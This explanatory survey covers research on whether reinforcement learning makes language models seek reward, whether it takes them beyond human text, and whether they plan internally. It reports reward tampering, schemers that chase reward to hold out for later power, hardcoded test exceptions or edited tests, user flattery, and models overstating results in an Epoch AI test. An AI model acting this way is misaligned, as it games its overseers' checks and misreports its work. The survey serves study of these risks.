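Cohen uses a thought experiment to explain when an agent might start to care about the reward signal itself. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent tests which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper. An agent that plans far ahead would then try to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

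The agent must be at least as good as people at guessing where its reward comes from, and must see the value of testing its guesses. Testing must have little downside, and the explanation involving the camera must not seem far less plausible than the alternative. Cohen thinks a chess program fails this last condition, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would also have little reason to experiment.

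When the interviewers raise Turner's essay, Cohen says he thinks a system could not get far more reward than any person "without trying". He regards "it wants to win" and "it believes that reward comes from winning" as two descriptions of the same thing, so for him a chess program that only tries to win is not a counterexample. The dispute is therefore partly about words, but there is also a substantive question of whether a more general agent will settle on the task as the explanation of its reward or consider other explanations.

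Cohen's stronger reply is about an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could tamper with whatever it observes. Language models usually get their aim from written instructions, and the grader computes their reward after they finish, without showing it to them. But a coding agent sees test results as it works, and a chatbot sees its users' thanks. Cohen suggests that an assistant could in effect come to maximise how often it hears phrases like "perfect, that's great".

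### Models that have read about reward

In 2022 Turner argued that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew what reward was, just as children love their friends before they learn about the brain. Turner has since withdrawn this argument as it applies to language models. A pretrained model can already write "the grader will probably check this" early in training, and if that thought leads to a better score, the training update strengthens it. Pretraining text also contains a stereotype of clever AIs that crave reward, and a model might apply that stereotype to itself.

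Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously. The prediction would be wrong if a model, across varied tasks, chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. This would count only if developers had not told the model to maximise reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so. Writing code that only fools the tests would not count.

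*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a looser definition. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The researchers found that this dependence grew during the RL of one OpenAI model. A model could meet their definition but not Turner's if, for example, it wrote code in whatever style it thought the grader liked but never tampered with a score. Their finding therefore counts against the idea that RL leaves models indifferent to graders, but it does not refute Turner's prediction.

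### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a framework that covers both sides of this dispute. It describes a model in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence if removing it would change the model's action probabilities more. RL increases the influence of patterns that lead to rewarded actions, so training favours a motive that produces those actions whether or not it is about reward.

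To predict which motives will gain influence, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding model, actions lead to passed tests and a good score from a reward model, which together determine the reward. Reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the model, and that influence has further consequences in the world. Three kinds of motive can do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want the reward, or want to keep their influence over the model's behaviour.
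- Schemers want some later consequence, such as long-term power, and seek reward because it keeps them in place until they can get it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives and habits, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the user in another, which together earn full reward.

If the reward is flawed, the motive that developers intended is not on this list, because a model can score higher by departing from it. Training could still produce that motive, however. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian evidence, with the prior being how likely each motive was to arise. A habit is quick to execute and needs no reasoning about graders, but a single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler than hundreds of habits. There are also many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might favour schemers, although one commenter objected that such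 counts mean little without knowing what neural networks learn easily.

The variety of training tasks should affect the outcome too. *Physics of RL*, a post that sets out a toy mathematical model, divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it does not. With one kind of task, a policy gradient changes the log-odds of such reasoning at a rate proportional to

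p × (1 − p) × (s₁ − s₀)

where p is the share of attempts that include the reasoning, and s₁ and s₀ are the success rates with it and without it. If both succeed equally often, training does not favour either. If the model masters the task without thinking about reward, the advantage of such thinking disappears. But a trick for one kind of task improves mainly through practice on that task, while thinking about the grader may help on hundreds of kinds and gain strength from all of them. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rare, provided that it helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

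Those assumptions still need testing on real models. In December 2026 Apollo Research introduced trait selection decomposition, a method for studying which training pressures make a trait more common.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen further divides fitness-seekers into three types. One wants a high reward for the whole training episode, another wants the rewards that follow its current action, and a third wants to influence the model's behaviour after release, even if that means less reward now. The first two behave identically if the only reward comes at the end of an episode. Mallen also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal, and if training never uses the rest of that reasoning, that part may disappear and leave only the desire for reward.

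By May 2026, Mallen judged in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that the misbehaviour of current models was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. This assessment of the trend goes against the stronger forms of Turner's view.

Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to act for the sake of its score is assuming that training falls short of the optimum in a particular, known way, so researchers should show that they can predict such shortfalls before anyone relies on them. One known shortfall is that RL cannot reinforce what a model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish RL without having tried some kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores.

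The framework also leaves out much that could shape a model's motives. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen acknowledges that a model's reflection on its own aims might be the main cause of its motives. Culture could also matter, as it does for people, once AI systems share memories and learn from one another.

### Four motives for the same code

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and give it a reward of 1 when every unit test passes. One task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If the tests are correct, the model could write a correct function with the goal of helping the user, passing the tests or pleasing the grader, or it could do so out of habit. It would receive the same reward in each case.

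After training, the model encounters a test that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The motives lead to different behaviour in this case, and the behaviour differs in another way if the model also learns that a reviewer will read the code and mark down special exceptions.

| Motive | The test is wrong | A reviewer will also penalise exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | Writes the correct rule, lets the test fail and reports the mistake | Does the same |
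| Making the tests pass | Adds an exception for 1900, or changes the test | Still makes the test pass |
| Pleasing the grader | Adds the exception if it expects only the test result to count | Writes the correct rule and reports the mistake |
| A habit without a goal | Writes the usual rule, then does whatever it usually did after a failed test | Probably does the same |

An exception for 1900 is therefore weak evidence, because a habit could also produce it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. Honest behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model that optimises for a strict grader's approval will also report the mistake.

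The model's written reasoning also does not settle whether reward is its goal. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward, but it might also be talking loosely about doing well, imitating how AIs reason in stories, or seeking reward as a step towards some other goal. OpenAI's o3 reasoned about reward late in its training, and some readers concluded that it simply wanted reward. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

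Experimenters can learn more by changing one thing at a time, as in the table's last column. Removing the grader is less informative than it sounds, because a model that wants reward may act as if it were still being trained, in case it is.

If some tests are also wrong during training, the motives no longer lead to the same reward. Suppose the model samples ten answers to the leap-year task, and one contains the exception for 1900. That answer earns 1 and the others earn 0, so its advantage is 0.9 and theirs is −0.1, and the update makes the exception more likely. If none of the ten contains the exception, the reward doesn't change the model. An honest model can therefore stay honest under a flawed grader, as long as it never happens to try cheating.

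Even when the update does reinforce the exception, it may not change the model's goals. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a model with good goals might instead learn the false belief that its developers want code to match the tests even when the tests are wrong. It would then stop adding exceptions once the developers convinced it otherwise, while a model whose goal was for the tests to pass would keep adding them.

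## Whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond human text

Reinforcement learning (RL) can strengthen only what a model already tries, so sceptics conclude that it just makes a model more reliable at things its base model had learned to do from human text. Others think RL can build abilities the base model lacked. Much of the evidence comes from letting models attempt the same problem many times.

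### Success over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with a large k gives an idea of how many problems it can solve at all.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem while lowering its score with many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its expected score is 2% with one attempt per problem and about 99% with 256. RL then raises the chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0 on the second. The trained model's expected score is 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 256, because it never solves the second problem. The base model scores higher from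 35 attempts onward.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained on mathematics by RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Tests of programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

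A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base model solved 25 questions in less than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

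They then measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. On two competition problems, those answers were about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers. This suggests, though from very few problems, that RL was selecting from what the base model already tended to write. By contrast, when developers trained a model on solutions written by a stronger one, it solved more problems than its base model at every k, so comparing the number of problems solved can detect new abilities.

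Work from 2026 mostly repeats the finding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing its most probable token, solved only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random samples per problem. The study attributes most of the early improvement to better formatting, but finds that longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

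### What counts as a new ability

A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of solving it. Whether it can already solve the problem depends partly on what "can" means. Language models give every answer some probability, so any base model would solve every problem with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing tokens at random would too.

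The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Davis and Recht's analysis as formal proof that the base model's latent ability limits RLVR. But that result applies when the base model can never produce a correct answer. In practice the limit depends on how many attempts someone can make, and RL adds something important if it lets the model solve a problem in a feasible number of attempts when the base model would need a billion.

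Reinforcement learning (RL) can take a model beyond human text because it changes which attempts the model makes next. Suppose a solution requires four unusual steps, and a base model takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. It will find the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts. But if partial solutions earn some reward, a few hundred attempts may be enough to make the first step common, a few hundred more to make the second common, and so on. RL reinforces only what the current model already does occasionally, but by the end of training the model reliably finds a solution that the base model almost never found.

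### Longer training and combined skills

Several groups have looked for cases in which reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked before. In 2025 Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia used a method called *ProRL* to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The KL penalty normally keeps a model close to its starting point, so they periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On mathematics, where it was already strong, pass@k at large k often stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

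*BroRL* (2025) continues training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. More of the same training eventually made it worse. Sampling more attempts per problem restarted progress, and within about 98 hours the model passed the level that the older method reached after 134 hours. This makes sense if the missing solutions were too rare to turn up often in smaller samples.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in its training text. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary RL failed too, because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers began instead by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and switched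 to all-or-nothing scoring once the model occasionally succeeded. For about 450 training steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its score suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Their results also suggest a limit to this. In another set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but did much worse on problems that called for an unconventional approach.

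Studies of whether models can learn to combine skills seem to conflict. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem required both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a much better result with invented functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function does, then used RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model could then handle pairs of functions it had not seen together and chains longer than any in training. Next-token training on the same data produced neither ability.

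The difference may come from what the training rewarded. In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, but RL on even simple combinations did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Yuan and colleagues also argue that pessimistic pass@k results come mainly from tests on which base models already do well, leaving little for RL to add.

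It is hard to know what text a commercial base model was trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on a made-up rewriting game. Each rule replaces a short string with one letter, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The network first learned to predict long chains of single steps. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter within 256 tokens, too few to write out every step on the harder problems.

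On the two hardest levels, the base network solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the network solved some of them within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge steps. For instance, it might rewrite "bae" directly as "a" instead of going through "bc". Training the network to imitate successful attempts worked faster at first but then stalled. The network copied everything in those attempts, including invalid steps that happened not to spoil the answer. RL also used failed attempts, so it discouraged steps that were more common in them than in successful ones.

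Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used RL to train Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of increasing difficulty. It also used a shortcut that no training problem had demonstrated or required, applying it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

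This is good evidence that reinforcement learning produced new procedures, though modest ones. The base models knew the individual steps, and the length limit made the shortcuts necessary. With a longer limit, the base models might have solved many of the same problems without the shortcuts.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that RL produced no new strategies. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with scrambled number names, either by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models that had learned only one method scored about 50% or 60% after RL. A model that had learned both, and at first chose between them at random, learned through RL which method suited which problem and scored at least 95%. RL also improved how well it carried out the methods, but both methods came from the examples it had learned from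 before RL.

These runs lasted 500 to 1,000 training steps and included a KL penalty. In the rewriting game, merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps. Short training may therefore explain some of the negative results, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Agents that use tools could benefit more, since they can base each action on the result of the last. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions that need two searches, with the second depending on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five, so the result only weakly supports their claim that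 RL expands what an agent can do. Their comparison with imitation is stronger. A model trained on expert demonstrations for the same problems solved only 73 questions, missing nine that the RL model solved and solving one that the RL model missed.

### Why reinforcement learning helps after prediction

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case mathematically to explain why prediction can leave an ability well hidden even if it is already present. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A share q of the training texts include a running tally, updated at each digit, before the answer. The others give only the answer.

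A network quickly learns to write out the tally, but it would need an impractical number of examples to learn to give the answer for a long string in one step. It therefore reproduces the mixture in its training data. With probability q it writes out the tally and is right, and otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, or 62.5% if q is 0.25.

If the network always picks the most probable next token, it can do worse. A tally starts with the first digit of the string, and so do half of the one-digit guesses. After writing that digit, the network either continues the tally or stops, with odds of q to (1 − q)/2. When q is below 1/3, it always stops, and its answers are no better than coin tosses.

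RL fixes this within a few rounds. In the simplest version, the network answers many questions, and researchers train it again on its correct answers only. All the tallies survive but only half of the guesses do, so the new share of tallies is

2q / (1 + q)

which doubles the odds of writing a tally. Starting from q = 0.01, six rounds raise it to about 0.39. Picking the most probable token then always produces a tally and a correct answer. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and saw the same behaviour in transformers, the type of network that language models use. When they trained a network to multiply five-digit numbers, RL took its accuracy from almost 0% to 100%.

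The network had already learned the method before RL but seldom used it, so looking only at its most probable answers would give the impression that RL had created the ability. The theory assumes that the training text contains correct worked examples, however rare, and so explains the kind of improvement that Yue and colleagues describe. In the hardest multiplication test, with seven-digit numbers and few worked examples, the network did not learn the method from prediction, and RL could not make up for this.

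*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why, in RLHF, RL with a reward model usually works better than direct training on people's comparisons of answers. The comparisons contain a fixed amount of information, and passing them through a reward model cannot add any. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, the two methods have the same best solution. In a test on summarising posts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, however, GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human one 49.7% of the time after direct training. When the researchers used the same comparisons to train a reward model and had it rank new summaries for further training, the figure rose to 56–59%.

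The explanation that the experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* did not rule out is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn the simpler task from fewer examples, and RL then searches for a policy that does well by the standard the network has learned. If so, RL's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. It nearly did with two-word summaries, where the win rates were 21.9% and 23.2%. The paper also reports no benefit when the score depended on overlap with a hidden reference text, which a judge would need to know.

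Training in mathematics and programming does not require a reward model learned from human preferences. A proof checker can check arguments that no person has read, which gives training information that human text does not contain. Answers in these fields are often easier to check than to find, which may help explain why RL has been so effective there.

### Whether imitation has a human ceiling

In the 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on existential risk from AI, argued that prediction alone can take a model beyond the level of human writers. The dispute so far has assumed that it cannot. The web probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting them has to factor the product, which is far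 harder when the numbers are large. Similarly, a scientist can report an experiment's result after running it, whereas a model has to predict the result from the description.

Yudkowsky argues that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement well past human ability. This does not mean that training will produce such ability, and Yudkowsky accepted that GPT would not factor large numbers. Better prediction also does not always mean better performance. A model that perfectly predicted mediocre chess players would play mediocre chess if sampled in the ordinary way.

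A model trained to imitate chess players can play better than any of them if its sampling temperature is lowered. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on records of online chess games, using only players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but not the board positions or rules. At a temperature close to zero, where a network nearly always plays its most probable move, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 without any reinforcement learning.

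The low temperature acts like a majority vote. Suppose players find the best move in a certain position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of a dozen mistakes, each in no more than 10% of games. A network that copies these players exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks their most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, where every player contributes equally, ordinary sampling cannot beat the best player. The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of variety in its data.

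In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to facts. They trained GPT-2 on texts by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and made independent errors about the rest. The model correctly answered more than 80% of questions about that world. A model can also do better than its sources by relying on whoever writes most about a subject, or by combining facts known to different people.

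A model trained only to imitate people can therefore outperform the best of them, so outperforming people does not alone show that reinforcement learning was responsible. Still, voting among players cannot find a chess move that none of them plays, and a model can join facts only through the kinds of connections it has learned to make.

### Mathematics that was in no training text

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that this can happen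 with no outside force. Their proof also has a version that a computer can check, and Terence Tao described the result in the post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

Another result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that are slightly faster, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying large integers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, the company proved that, in the standard model for such calculations, about n√(log n) operations are enough and no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier's December article *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* describes the result, which also has a machine-checked proof.

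These proofs did not exist when the models were trained, so the models could not have copied them. The multiplication result also contradicted expert opinion. David Harvey, who helped discover the earlier n log n method, noted in October that experts had widely believed that bound to be the best possible. Repeating the most common view in the training text would have meant answering that an improvement was unlikely. Bender can still call the proofs remixes, but only in a sense of "remix" that allows for major discoveries.

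The results are much less informative about RL. An agent can use tools, build on other agents' work and discard ideas that fail a check, all of which could make a base model more capable too. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 99%. The agents did not work independently, so this is only an illustration of how a large search can find something that a single attempt rarely would. To isolate the effect of RL, someone would have to run the same search with the base model, using the same tools and budget.

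People's contributions are also hard to separate from the agents'. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method for the September proof after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents would deserve less credit for choosing the approach, though they still had to produce a complete proof that the checker accepted.

In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by contrast, two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments trying to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

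One test of two models does not establish a general limit, and many human researchers would also fail to rediscover a particular method on demand. Nor is the result evidence against RL specifically, which developers use heavily on models of this kind. A plausible reason for the difference is the quality of the feedback. A proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is valid, often within seconds, while a training experiment is slow and expensive and may give a misleading result. If that is the reason, RL should take models furthest beyond human text where a computer can easily check the work, and progress should be slower in fields where even experts need months to tell whether an idea was good.

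## Whether models plan and search internally

A correct proof or a working program does not show whether the model compared several approaches or followed a learned routine. Researchers try to find out by examining a network's internal activity while it runs and altering that activity to see how the output changes.

### What would count as a learned optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and its objective, such as prediction loss or expected reward, is the base objective. The model's own objective is the mesa-objective. Developers don't write the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the base objective even when the model scores well in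 training.

The term describes the algorithm that a network runs and does not imply a smaller agent inside it. Designers built search by hand into TreeQN, a game-playing network that expands a tree of possible actions and predicted situations before it estimates how good each action is. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it.

They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, because its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving like a brick. To identify a mesa-optimiser, researchers would therefore have to look inside the network for representations of several options, an objective that scores them and a step that turns the scores into a choice. They would also need to intervene,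 for example by raising the internal score of one option and checking whether the network chooses it more often. Experiments on language models have so far found some of these parts.

### Othello-GPT and its internal board

Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested a small version of this claim with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the discs they enclose. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, such as E3, without showing it the board or the rules.

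After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified the state of a square (empty, black or white) 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for an untrained network of the same design.

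A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network might not use it. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues edited the internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. The network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had made no difference. For boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network was evidently using its internal board to work out which moves were legal.

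The simplest kind of probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the model's activity, had failed in the original study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that such probes work when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

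These experiments show that a network can learn a model of a situation from sequences alone. But Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves determines the board exactly, while a news story leaves out most of what happened. The experiments also provide no evidence of planning. A network can represent the position without working out how to win, and Othello-GPT learned from random games, so nothing in its training favoured good moves over bad ones.

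### Choosing words before writing them

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

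The "rabbit" feature also affected the words in between, by making phrases such as "like a" more likely. When the researchers suppressed it, the model tended to write a different line, ending in "habit". They injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually adjusted the rest of the line too. A poem about moonlight, for instance, continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

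This is goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale, since changing the planned ending changes the words that lead to it. The evidence for internal search is weaker. Two candidate words were active at once and the model used one, but the experiment doesn't show that it computed the line each would lead to before selecting one. The rhyme and the subject could simply have activated both words, and the model could have used the more strongly activated one. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

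*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found a shorter kind of look-ahead in the same model. Alexander used this study of line breaks to argue that predictors can contain elaborate mechanisms. Suppose lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so if "aluminum" is next, the model should predict a line break. A feature for "aluminum" combines with features for the remaining space to activate another feature that predicts the break. A word that the model has not yet written therefore helps determine the token before it.

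The researchers confirmed part of this mechanism by replacing the internal character count with a different one, which changed the model's prediction. Inserting the symbols "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark positions in a file, also disrupted it. But the network did not seem to check every word that might come next, because Haiku's predictions did not fit a mechanism that would move probability to the line break from all the words that were too long. Comparing the length of one likely word with the space available is very different from searching among plans.

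### How common this kind of planning is

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a model that represents a future word is planning only if that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to first write words that lead up to it (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the "is" is not evidence of backward planning.

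One study tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its circuits contained features for the coming noun. Switching those features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Middle-sized models had similar features but activated fewer of them when they got the article wrong.

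Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen altered features at the end of the first line to change the rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words had. The usual mechanism was closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Claude, in which the network used the first line to determine the rhyme near the end of the second.

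Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found backward planning in all 23 models they tested, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Given a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers changed its internal activity at one token to steer it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word from the planned rhyme family more often than chance would predict, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

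The two studies' results on couplets differ, perhaps partly because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where it still cued the original rhyme. Both studies found that planning is stronger in larger models.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that probing can easily lead researchers to overestimate how much a model plans. They could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models, which still relied on the word that ended the first line. If that word is "fright", a model can follow the constraint of rhyming with it without having chosen "night" in advance.

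### Look-ahead in networks trained on games

Networks trained by reinforcement learning on games provide clearer evidence of longer planning. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the conventional search it is normally combined with. The network alone picks a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Activity on the squares involved in later moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its present move.

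This suggests that the network looks ahead to where a move will lead, though it does not show that the network compares many branches as a conventional chess program does. Its training also complicates the comparison with language models. Leela's network learns from games the program plays against itself, but one of its training targets is the move choice the conventional search produced, so the network partly learns to imitate a planner.

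A 2025 study by Bush and colleagues avoids this problem. They examined an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. Nobody had given the agent a planning algorithm or examples from one. Yet the researchers could read from its internal activity which way it was going to push each box, and watch it develop these plans over several internal steps. When they altered a plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match. During training, the agent began to plan at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation before moving. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time.

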